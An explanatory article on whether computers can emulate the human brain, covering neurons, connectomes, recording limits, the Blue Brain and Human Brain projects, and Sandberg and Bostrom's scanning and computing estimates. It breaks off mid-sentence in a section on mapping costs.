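# Can AI emulate the human brain? Brain copying, general intelligence and the motor skill of machines

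## What it would mean for a machine to emulate a brain

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that would reproduce how one brain works, including nearly all of its neurons and the connections between them. Neuroscientists have built early models of this kind for worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, but none is fully accurate yet. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a separate effort. Its developers want programs that can answer questions, write software or steer a robot, and most do not need those programs to work like a brain. Robotics adds the problem of getting a machine to move about and handle objects.

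Copying a human brain, matching human intelligence and matching human motor skill are separate problems, though popular discussion tends to treat them as one. Someone could doubt that anyone will ever copy a brain and still expect machines to match human intelligence, or could expect very intelligent machines that remain poor at clearing a table. Understanding why requires some background on what brains and AI models consist of.

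### Neurons, spikes, synapses and neuromodulators

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Woodruff's *What is a neuron?* explains that it receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along a thin fibre called the axon. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down, and their effects add together. According to *How Neurons Communicate*, a chapter of an open textbook from OpenTextBC, a neuron always fires when its voltage reaches about −55 millivolts. The voltage then shoots up to about +40 millivolts and falls back, in a brief event called an action potential, or spike. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a neuron that falls just short of the threshold sends none.

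A synapse is where one neuron passes a signal to another. At most synapses, a spike triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. This takes about a millisecond. A smaller number of synapses are electrical, with channels that join the two cells directly and let current flow across almost at once. Synapses also strengthen, weaken, disappear and form anew over time, and OpenTextBC describes this plasticity as the basis of learning and memory.

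A map of a circuit's wiring is not enough to work out what the circuit will do, because its behavior also depends on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine. Only a few small clusters of neurons make them, but the chemicals spread widely and alter how other neurons respond to ordinary neurotransmitters, according to *Reductionistic Explanations of Cognitive Information Processing*. *Dopamine maintains network synchrony via direct modulation of gap junctions*, a study of the nerve cells that drive the heartbeat in crustaceans, describes modulators as able to reconfigure a network to produce entirely distinct outputs.

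### Artificial neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network is a program that consists of simple numerical units and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. A unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome on. Early designers took the idea loosely from neurons, and the vocabulary has stayed. The likeness of parts is slight: Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, holds that these networks have very little in common with actual brain tissue. (Whether trained networks end up processing information in ways that resemble a brain is a different matter, which researchers can measure.)

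A language model is a large artificial neural network for text. Its weights start as random numbers. During training, the model receives a stretch of text, often from the internet, and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation, uses a method called backpropagation to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text makes the predictions good. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve tasks. They choose the layout of the network, the data and the measure of error, while the training process sets the individual weights. They don't need a diagram of a brain at any stage.

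### Simulation and emulation

"Simulation" and "emulation" are more or less interchangeable in ordinary speech, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes them using a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation is a model that matches the original system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

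Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the level of detail considered. A model that reproduced every connection between neurons but treated each neuron as a simple formula, with none of the chemistry inside the cell, would be an emulation at the level of neurons but only a simulation at the level of molecules. No level is right by definition, and it is still unknown which one a faithful copy needs.

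Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the statistical patterns of the text, so it can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model falls short because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and a great many different brains could have produced the same text.

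This thought experiment gives good reason to doubt that a model trained on someone's writing is a copy of that person, but it has much less bearing on the model's competence. A model that invents a childhood for the diarist might still do the diarist's bookkeeping correctly, and a perfect emulation would share the diarist's weaknesses.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Linssen and Koene, in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, use "mechanistic simulation" for what Zanichelli and colleagues would call "emulation". Schons, who led the 2025 survey, is himself inconsistent. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, he says that language models are in a sense "brain simulators" because they replicate some human behaviour. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he denies that they are brain simulators because their architecture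 differs from the brain's. The Allen Institute wording fits the survey's own definitions, under which a simulation can have any architecture. The two statements differ only in wording, since in both he holds that language models imitate human behaviour by means other than the brain's.

### The requirements for a minimal brain emulation

A definition based on "the same internal causes" is hard to apply without a checklist. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online summary of the survey, lists five requirements for what it calls a minimal brain emulation. The table compares a language model against each requirement.

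| Requirement | What it means | What a language model has |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all neurons | The model covers approximately every neuron of the brain in question | No counterpart to the neurons of any brain |
| Accurate connectome | Connections follow a map of real tissue, down to the synapses | A layout that engineers designed, with weights that began as random numbers |
| Cell types | Different kinds of neuron behave differently | Units that represent no biological cell type |
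| Point neurons, at least | Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold | Units that pass on numbers and never fire |
| Spike-scale timing | The model runs on the timescale of real spikes, which is milliseconds | An order of words, with no durations |

A language model meets none of the five, and nobody built it to. It comes closest on the neurons, because its units at least add up weighted inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues rank networks of such non-spiking units one step below point neurons on their scale of neuronal accuracy.

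Emulating the brain's cell types is more demanding than it may look. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* points out that, in principle, every neuron behaves differently because each has its own configuration of ion channels. If these differences followed no pattern, measuring one neuron would not help in modelling another. Grouping neurons into types lets a modeller measure a few cells of a type and apply the results to the others. A network of identical units leaves out the differences between individual neurons and between types.

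A model emulates a brain only if it represents that brain's neurons, however many parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) it has. Schons estimates that the largest AI models of late 2025 had on the order of a trillion parameters. A model of a mouse brain would need roughly that many, at 10,000 for each of its 70 million neurons, and a model of a human brain would need about a thousand times more. But a language model of that size does not emulate a mouse brain, because its parameters are fitted to text and represent none of the mouse's neurons.

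A model can also have the right number of neurons but lack the accurate connectome that emulation requires. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the usual figure for a human brain. They had no map of the brain's synapses, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is much too coarse to show single cells.

Zanichelli and colleagues stress that meeting the five minimum requirements does not show how faithful a model is, which is a separate, quantitative question. The requirements leave out plasticity and neuromodulators, so a model could meet them without being able to learn anything. Schons asks for much more from what he calls a biologically faithful emulation: connections that grow and disappear, neurons with several compartments, interacting systems of neuromodulators, non-neural cells and a virtual body.

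The meaning of "nearly all" is also uncertain. The full report counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the biological brain, while the online summary requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A well-known 2024 model of the fruit fly brain has a little over 127,000 neurons, by the count in Schons's guide. That is about 91% of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, so the model meets the full report's threshold but not the online summary's.

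The number of neurons in a human brain is uncertain by more than either margin. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure of 86 billion to a study of four male brains, which, by his analysis, shows only that the average is between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five female brains, using the same method, gave 61 to 73 billion. Nobody can yet say with confidence how many neurons would make up 95% of a human brain's total, but this makes little practical difference while models of the human brain fall short in so many other ways.

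### The popular argument as separate claims

With these distinctions in place, it is possible to look at a common line of reasoning about why human-like machines must be far away. People seldom write it out in full. Reconstructed, it goes like this:

1. We do not understand the brain.
2. We cannot build what we do not understand.
3. So machines will not reach human intelligence, at least not soon.
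4. The clumsiness of robots confirms this.
5. So the killer robots of film are far off.

Any one of these claims could be false while the others were true, though each sounds as if it supports the next.

Neuroscientists have left a great deal about the brain unmeasured, but whether we understand it also depends on what counts as understanding. That is in dispute, and *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) proposes a new definition based on function. By a generous enough standard, we might already understand the brain fairly well. The argument that we cannot build a brain because we do not understand it would then lose its premise, though it could still be true that nobody can build what nobody understands. Machines could still fall short of human intelligence for other reasons, and understanding the brain would not provide the hardware to emulate it. The Allen Institute expects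 a human brain emulation to need something like an entire data centre.

The principle that we cannot build what we do not understand may get some of its appeal from a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman, which Schons quotes: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Feynman treats being able to create a thing as a condition of understanding it, which is the converse of the principle. The two are easy to confuse, but neither follows from the other. Schons cites Feynman in favour of building first, because he expects a working model to be a way of finding out how brains work.

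Even if both claims are true, and nobody will build a copy of a brain before somebody understands one, it doesn't follow that machines will not reach human intelligence. That conclusion also requires the assumption that copying the brain is the only way to get there. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than a bird's feathers and muscles. In his guide he allows that language models may reach human-scale intelligence by imitating people, without being digital brains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is about whether emulations could make the arrival of very capable AI safer, a question that would make little sense if such AI had to wait for emulation.

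The aeroplane is only one case of engineers reaching a natural ability by another route, and intelligence might turn out to be different. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) less flatteringly compares AI's imitation of brain-like behaviour to the way glass crystals imitate the sparkle of a diamond. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose. A neuroscientist studying the causes of a disease needs the mechanism of the brain, whereas an employer who wants a report written may need only the result. The argument depends mostly on the assumption, usually unstated, that copying the brain is the only way to achieve intelligence.

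Robots may be clumsy because they have weak hands, poor sensors or too little training data, rather than because they lack general intelligence. People can lose the ability to move and keep their intelligence. The disease ALS destroys the motor neurons that control voluntary movement, and OpenTextBC describes how patients who can no longer move may still write e-mail using electrodes that pick up their brain activity. Flies, in contrast, are agile without being highly intelligent. They walk, and fly with rapid manoeuvres, on about 140,000 neurons. A machine's motor skill therefore may not show how intelligent it is. Someone who thinks that intelligence has to develop through movement could fairly object that the ALS patients grew up with working bodies. But that is a theory about how minds form, and it needs evidence beyond the clumsiness of robots.

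Killer robots in films usually have a human-like mind, a strong and agile body, and a wish to harm people. A real machine with all three may well be far off. This could be true even if every earlier claim were wrong, since a machine could be intelligent and dexterous without being inclined to attack anyone. But a machine can be dangerous without most of these traits. For example, a weapon can find a target and fly into it without a human-like mind or hands.

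## The case that ignorance of the brain rules out emulation

The claim that we do not understand the brain is too vague to rule out emulation, but a pessimist can make it more precise. An emulation has to reproduce the causes of a brain's activity, and modellers can reproduce only the causes that someone has measured or can infer. Neuroscientists have measured few of these causes, and a complete wiring diagram would still leave many unknown. Their usual methods of analysis may not help them understand the brain, however much data they collect. The people who promised a simulated human brain by now have not produced one.

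### Recordings of living brains

A modeller needs recordings of neural activity to supply values that can't be read from anatomy, such as how often a neuron fires, and later to check the finished model. When recordings are missing, the modeller has to guess more of these values and will catch fewer of the wrong guesses.

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Researchers have come closest with the larval zebrafish, where they have covered about 80% of the brain. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, they have recorded about half. The record for a mouse is around a million neurons, or 1 to 2% of its brain. For humans, Schons rounds the share to zero, since doctors record from single neurons only in clinical settings and in very small volumes of tissue.

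Even these percentages overstate how much neural activity researchers can record. The high counts come from calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent marker brightens when a neuron is active. The microscope often takes between 1 and 30 pictures a second, but a spike lasts about a millisecond, so the method misses many individual spikes. Electrodes can time each spike to the millisecond, but they record only hundreds or a few thousand neurons at once. Most large recordings last only minutes or hours, and researchers usually have to hold the animal's head still, which prevents much of its normal behaviour.

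Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the rate at which researchers can collect data from neurons has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. A newer method, voltage imaging, can follow tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish at close to the speed of spikes, though only for short periods so far. The gap may therefore close soon for small animals. Mammals are harder because physical constraints limit how many neurons researchers can observe at once in a living brain. Schons thinks that robust recording of a whole mouse brain may not arrive until late this century, if at all.

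All these methods track electrical activity. Researchers measure the brain's chemical activity even less completely. Brains use hundreds of neuromodulatory signals, and sensors exist for only a small fraction of them.

### Maps of dead tissue

Mapping a brain's wiring is easier in one respect, because the animal is dead and researchers can take as long as they need. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

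The pictures show the shapes of cells and where they meet, but very little about molecules. They seldom show which neurotransmitter a synapse uses, which receptors receive it or which ion channels a neuron has. Schons wrote in October 2025 that no connectome with molecular labels existed yet. He expects one fairly soon, thanks to expansion microscopy, which swells tissue until an ordinary light microscope can make out synapses and labelled proteins. Data on both structure and activity from the same individual help researchers learn how structure produces activity, but such matched data are exceptionally rare.

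The best human sample suggests how far the mapping has to go. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues describe a piece of cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach damaged tissue underneath. The researchers cut it into 5,019 slices and produced 1.4 petabytes of images, in which they found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Only about 16,000 of the cells are neurons, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. The rest are mostly glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, along with blood vessel cells.

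People who proofread 104 of the automatically traced neurons made about 640 to 760 corrections per neuron on average, depending on which of two versions of the tracing they started from. The software also missed 11% of the excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35% of the inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to fire. It put roughly one synapse in seven in the wrong class, so a model built straight from this map would have many connections that excite neurons they should inhibit, or the reverse. Shapson-Coe and colleagues consider it infeasible for a single laboratory to proofread the whole sample by hand. They also cannot exclude that years of epilepsy, or the drugs for it, subtly altered the tissue, although it looked normal under a light microscope.

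The sample has a volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres, about 0.00008% of an adult human brain, which has a volume of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for this share, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. The first is about right, and fits the description in Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* of "one-millionth of a whole brain". The second is some 80 times too small, probably because somebody put a percent sign after the fraction 0.000001. The sample holds an even smaller share of the brain's neurons, about 0.00002% of the usual total of 86 billion. The 104 neurons that people have fully proofread are about one in 800 million of that total.

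### What a wiring diagram leaves open

Even a flawless human connectome might show that one neuron contacts another at five places, but it would not directly show how strongly a spike in the first changes the voltage of the second, because that depends on the receptors at those synapses. Nor would it show how readily the second neuron fires, which depends on its ion channels. The modeller would also need to know which neuromodulators were acting and on which cells. And since the map is a snapshot, it would not contain the rules by which synapses change with use.

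Glia outnumbered neurons two to one in the human sample, and researchers do not know how much of what glia do an emulation could safely leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues ask the same question about gap junctions (the channels in electrical synapses) and particular proteins, and regard it as one of the field's central unsolved problems. Researchers do not even agree on how good an emulation would have to be, according to Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student who works on brain mapping, in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. His colleague Davy Deng notes that researchers have had the worm's full wiring diagram for decades but have not managed to emulate its brain activity. Deng concludes that wiring alone does not contain enough information.

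An experiment by Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) shows why we may not be able to fill in the missing values by adjusting them until the model behaves like the animal. They chose a small circuit in the lobster that drives rhythmic contractions of the gut. Its neurons fire in bursts, always in the same order, with a cycle of about a second and a half. Researchers already knew how its neurons connect, and its output is regular enough to compare precisely between animals.

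The team reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They allowed five possible strengths for four of the synapses and six for the other three, ranging from no effect at all to nearly complete control of the receiving neuron. They also made several versions of each neuron, with different mixtures of ion channels: five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third. Then they simulated every combination:

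5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 circuits

About 4 million of these, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. As a stricter test, the researchers compared the circuits with recordings from 99 real lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 of the model circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within the range of the real animals. These circuits had little in common. They included every combination of neuron versions. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from zero to the maximum, while the seventh had to be weak.

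A stricter comparison made little difference. Prinz and colleagues picked three successful circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and searched for others that came within 10% of them on all 15 features. They found hundreds of matches for each, and the strengths of most synapses still varied across the full range.

A modeller who had the correct wiring diagram and a recording of one lobster's rhythm could still find hundreds of models that closely matched the rhythm but had widely different settings, and the recording would give little reason to prefer one of them. This is a serious difficulty for emulation, which has to match the causes as well as the output. Two circuits that produce similar rhythms now might behave differently when the temperature changes or a neuromodulator arrives. Since this problem arises with only three neurons, emulating billions looks hopeless.

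The same result also offers some encouragement, because if hundreds of thousands of settings produce a healthy rhythm, perhaps any good set will do and nobody needs the exact values. The values still have to suit one another, since nearly 98% of the combinations failed. If researchers measure one synapse in one animal and the next synapse in another, the combined or averaged values may therefore describe a circuit that would not work in any lobster.

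More demanding tests should also shrink the list of candidates. Prinz and colleagues required each circuit to produce one rhythm under one set of conditions, and they say fewer circuits might pass if each also had to behave properly under various neuromodulators. Experiments in which a researcher silences or stimulates a chosen neuron and watches what the others do should narrow the list too. Recordings of undisturbed activity are the weakest evidence about a circuit's settings, and much of the existing data is of that kind.

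Real lobsters may differ from one another as much as the successful models do. Experimenters have found that single ion currents in the same identified neuron vary severalfold between animals, which supports the idea. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, cite both theory and experiment for the view that neurons tune their channels and synapses to hold a target level of activity. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, are more critical and question whether a database of models can settle how nature builds circuits. Even if all lobsters shared one setting, a modeller could not identify it from the rhythm alone.

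### Methods that fail on a microchip

Better instruments might fill many of these gaps. The pessimist can answer that more data would not bring understanding, because neuroscientists lack the analytical tools to interpret it. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the field's standard analytical tools to a microprocessor, a system they already understood and had complete data on.

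Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the processor in several early home computers. An almost identical version ran the games on an Atari console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, much as researchers do with brain tissue. That team's simulation is accurate enough to run the original games, and it gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor at every moment. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours.

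A classic way to study a brain is to damage a part and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, which one game needs at a certain point and another does not, but a careless researcher might conclude that one of them exists specifically to run Donkey Kong.

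They also looked for tuning, meaning a link between a unit's activity and some feature of the outside world. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them has a direct role in setting it. When the researchers averaged activity over small regions of the chip, they saw rhythms much like brain waves, but these were only by-products of the computation. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions identified some of the connections correctly and missed others. Another method, which reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying patterns, did identify the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

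These results have some value, but they fall far short of what an electrical engineering student learns about a processor. The student knows that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, and nobody could infer this from the analyses.

Jonas and Kording simulated the games only as they started up, with nobody playing, and they accept that the damage experiments might have been more informative with tasks involving a single operation. They also advise caution about generalising from processors to brains. But most of the differences make the chip easier to study. The chip involves no randomness and has one type of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Researchers therefore don't have much reason to trust methods on a brain if those methods cannot explain the chip.

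However, the study fits awkwardly into an argument against emulation, because the experiment depended on a working copy of the chip. The copy's makers needed to know the wiring diagram and how a transistor behaves, but they did not need any of the analyses that failed. Jonas and Kording say that the wiring diagram made the simulation possible, and that it helped to know exactly what each transistor does with its input.

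A pessimist can fairly respond that neuroscience lacks this second ingredient. A transistor has three terminals and follows a fixed rule, whereas a neuron is partly random, far more complicated and connected to thousands of others. Researchers cannot yet infer a neuron's rule from its anatomy. But the objection is now that we know too little about the brain's parts, not that we must understand how the whole brain thinks before we can copy it.

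### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The pessimist's last piece of evidence is a failed prediction. In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne to build detailed digital models of rodent brains. In July 2009 he told an audience in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain, saying, "We can do it within 10 years." Orbiter (2019) noted on the tenth anniversary that he had not succeeded.

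By then Markram had made a similar promise about the larger Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with him as director. He said that it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes what followed. In 2014 the project's three leaders cut much of its research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The following year the project's board voted to replace the leadership. The project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a whole human brain, after spending about €600 million and involving around 500 scientists.

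The project produced useful work, including detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and personalised computer models that doctors are testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. But it never combined these pieces into a whole. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," said Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who was a member of the project.

The official verdict is much more favorable. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an evaluation by outside experts for the European Commission, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) call the results impressive and credit the project with more than 3,000 publications. They describe its specific objective as building a shared computing infrastructure for neuroscience, which the project achieved with a platform called EBRAINS. The two verdicts are compatible because they apply to different aims, and only Markram's aim bears on emulation.

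Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 and declared its mission accomplished. In 2019 its researchers worked out rules for how neurons connect in the mouse neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and used them to generate wiring for 10 million neurons with 88 billion synapses. In 2023 they released a model of part of a young rat's cortex with over 4 million neurons in structural detail, according to Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements*. That is about 2% of the neurons in a rat's brain, assuming a rat has three times as many neurons as a mouse.

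Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* says that these models capture average information about mouse tissue and "are not exact digital twins of a specific brain". The largest piece of rodent brain that anyone has mapped synapse by synapse is about one cubic millimetre, so the researchers had to generate most of the wiring from statistical rules. The models therefore lack the accurate connectome that a minimal emulation needs. The lobster study also gives a reason to be wary of averages, because values that are each typical may not work together.

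This history is good evidence against confident ten-year forecasts, but weaker evidence against emulation itself. The two projects shared a founder and much of their approach, so they do not count as two independent failures. Quarrels over management and money disrupted the larger one. Its goal may also have been partly a sales pitch. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who took no part, doubts that the project would have got its funding without some "ridiculously ambitious goal". The modellers also started before the necessary data existed. They showed, as the pessimist would have predicted, that supercomputers and clever inference cannot make up for missing measurements, but they never got to try building the models with those measurements.

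### Impossible, distant or unproven

To show that emulation is impossible, a pessimist would have to find a gap in our knowledge that no future measurement could fill. The best candidate is the limit on recording from living mammals. If researchers can never observe single neurons in more than a small part of a human brain, they cannot fit a model directly to the whole brain's activity.

Mapping dead tissue does not face the same limit, so it may offer a way around the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, where researchers could measure both, and then applying the result to maps of larger brains. They admit that inferring function from structure is still an unsolved problem. The rules from a worm or a fish might not carry over to mammals, or a faithful copy might need details, such as the shapes of individual molecules, that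 no practical method could record for a whole brain. Confirming either possibility would come close to justifying the word "impossible", but nobody has done so. The lobster study shows only that one kind of evidence is insufficient.

The case that emulation is distant is much stronger, at least for humans. Researchers have mapped about a millionth of one human brain and proofread a tiny part of that. According to the McGovern Institute, researchers estimate that mapping the wiring of a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years, and an emulation needs more than the wiring. A faithful human emulation seems unlikely before most of these steps are complete for smaller brains. It is unclear how long that will take, because recording and mapping have both improved quickly, and we cannot infer from a list of missing measurements how long they will take to make.

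Neither side has proved its case. Nobody has a validated emulation of even the worm's 302 neurons, so optimists cannot cite a success and argue that the rest is a matter of scale. But the pessimists' evidence is limited to what researchers had measured by about 2025, and each new measurement weakens it. The worm will probably be the most revealing test. If researchers recorded all its neurons, labelled its synapses chemically, stimulated its cells one by one and still could not reproduce its behaviour, pessimists would have an argument that collecting more data could not refute.

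## The case that a brain could be copied without being understood

Most of the measurements that the pessimist finds missing concern the brain's parts, such as how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires. Optimists about emulation agree that these measurements are necessary, but deny that copying a brain also requires a theory of how it thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) defend this position in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where experts in neuroscience, microscopy and computing discussed what it would take to copy a human brain.

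### Parts and local rules

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain requires knowing how its cortex is organised and how it responds to signals, but very little about why it is organised that way. The modeller needs a database of the brain's components and connections, and the local rules for how each component changes from one moment to the next. A computer then applies the rules over and over. If the rules and the starting state are right, the model will reproduce whatever they produce in the real brain, even if nobody can explain it.

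For example, rhythmic firing across groups of neurons may help the brain bind separate features into one concept. A modeller would not need to know whether this is true. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct model of those properties will produce the rhythms and any binding that depends on them.

The simulated games chip is a small precedent, though an easy one, because its makers already knew the rule for a transistor.

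Sandberg and Bostrom do not claim that modellers could work with no understanding of the brain. Researchers need some theory to decide which data to collect, and they need to know enough about the brain's overall behaviour to recognise when a model has gone wrong. So the principle that we cannot build what we do not understand holds for the brain's parts, but nobody has shown that it holds for the brain as a whole.

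### Computability and scale separation

The argument assumes that brain activity is computable, meaning that a computer could in principle work out each state of the brain from the one before. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for exceptions only if these make no difference to behaviour. They list as a separate assumption that people could build a computer powerful enough for these calculations.

A computable brain might still be unpredictable. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until two copies are doing different things. An emulation would therefore diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that it stay within the range of what the original might have done, because brains are noisy and the original would also have behaved differently with slightly different noise.

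The more doubtful assumption is that some level of detail is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, meaning that small-scale events affect the larger scale only through a few summary quantities, so a model can keep those quantities and drop the rest. For example, a program can emulate an old computer by tracking the bits in its memory and ignoring the electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, however, predicting the large movements requires simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains also lack scale separation.

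One experiment they cite found that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This is a good reason to model every neuron, but it leaves open whether a modeller can ignore the molecules inside each one.

### Scanning, interpretation and simulation

Scanning would work much as brain mapping does now, with electron microscopes photographing slices of a dead brain. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across. To follow them, the workshop participants thought that each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) should measure 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, which comes to about 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels for a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 electron beams each, and every beam recording a million voxels a second. They supposed that only a tenth of the tissue would need the full resolution:

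1.1 × 10²⁰ voxels ÷ (1,000 × 1,000 × 10⁶ voxels per second) = 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.5 years

They thought microscopes of this kind might exist within ten years. By 2025 the best had 91 beams. Zanichelli and colleagues put the sustained speed of these microscopes at 100 to 200 million voxels a second, at most a fifth of what the plan required.

Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software has to line up the slices, fill in damaged areas, trace the neurons, find the synapses and sort the cells into types. It must then estimate how each cell and synapse behaves, which is the least certain step in the plan. Sandberg and Bostrom observed that the computer industry would keep improving processors even if nobody wanted to emulate a brain, but few people had a reason to work on reading function from images. They expected progress in that area to be among the hardest to forecast.

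The finished model would also need a simulated body and surroundings, or it would have nothing to sense or move. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that convincing surroundings would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain model would need.

They propose to work upwards from a single circuit, such as the retina, to a worm, an insect, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. With insects, experimenters could train an animal before scanning it and then check whether the emulation responded as the animal had learned to, which a generic model of the species would not do.

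### The computing needed to copy a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the memory and speed a computer would need to emulate a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. The table gives six of their eleven levels. The last column shows when they expected $1 million to buy the necessary speed. They extrapolated the earlier year from supercomputers and the later one from ordinary computers.

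| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| Spikes of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| The above, plus neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
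| The above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10 million | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| Every single molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

For the third row, they divided the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments and allowed 1,000 operations per compartment for each of 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 10²² operations a second. The estimates are rough, and their inputs for the second row multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total. However, they calculate that a tenfold increase in complexity would delay emulation by only about five years.

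The choice of level matters much more. In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected an emulation to need a level between the second and fourth rows. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need to model some parts down to the states or locations of protein complexes. Even within the majority's range, the speed varies by a factor of ten million, equivalent to 25 to 45 years of progress.

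Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the electrical level in the third row is enough, computing power should allow human emulations before the middle of the century. Spending $1 billion on the computer instead of $1 million would bring the dates for that row forward to between 2022 and 2049.

All these figures are for copying the brain. Matching what the brain can do might take much less, because a program can often reach the same result in fewer steps. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom list an estimate by Hans Moravec, a roboticist, who compared the retina with computer programs that process images in similar ways and scaled the result up to the whole brain. He arrived at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. That is about a ten-thousandth of the figure for a spiking model and a hundred-millionth of the figure for an electrical one. (An instruction is not quite the same as an arithmetic operation,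 but the gap is far too wide for this to matter.)

Moravec's method assumes that the rest of the brain is like the retina, which may be wrong. It also estimates only how powerful the computer must be, so somebody would still have to write the program. In an emulation, the scan supplies the program, so nobody has to understand it, but running it takes a far more powerful computer. Hardware powerful enough for human-level intelligence could therefore arrive decades before hardware that could run a copied brain.

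### What a map would cost

The price of mapping a neuron has fallen a long way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome of 1986 cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100. Both figures cover everything from preparing the tissue to correcting the traced neurons. If $100 were also the price in mammals, complete maps would cost:

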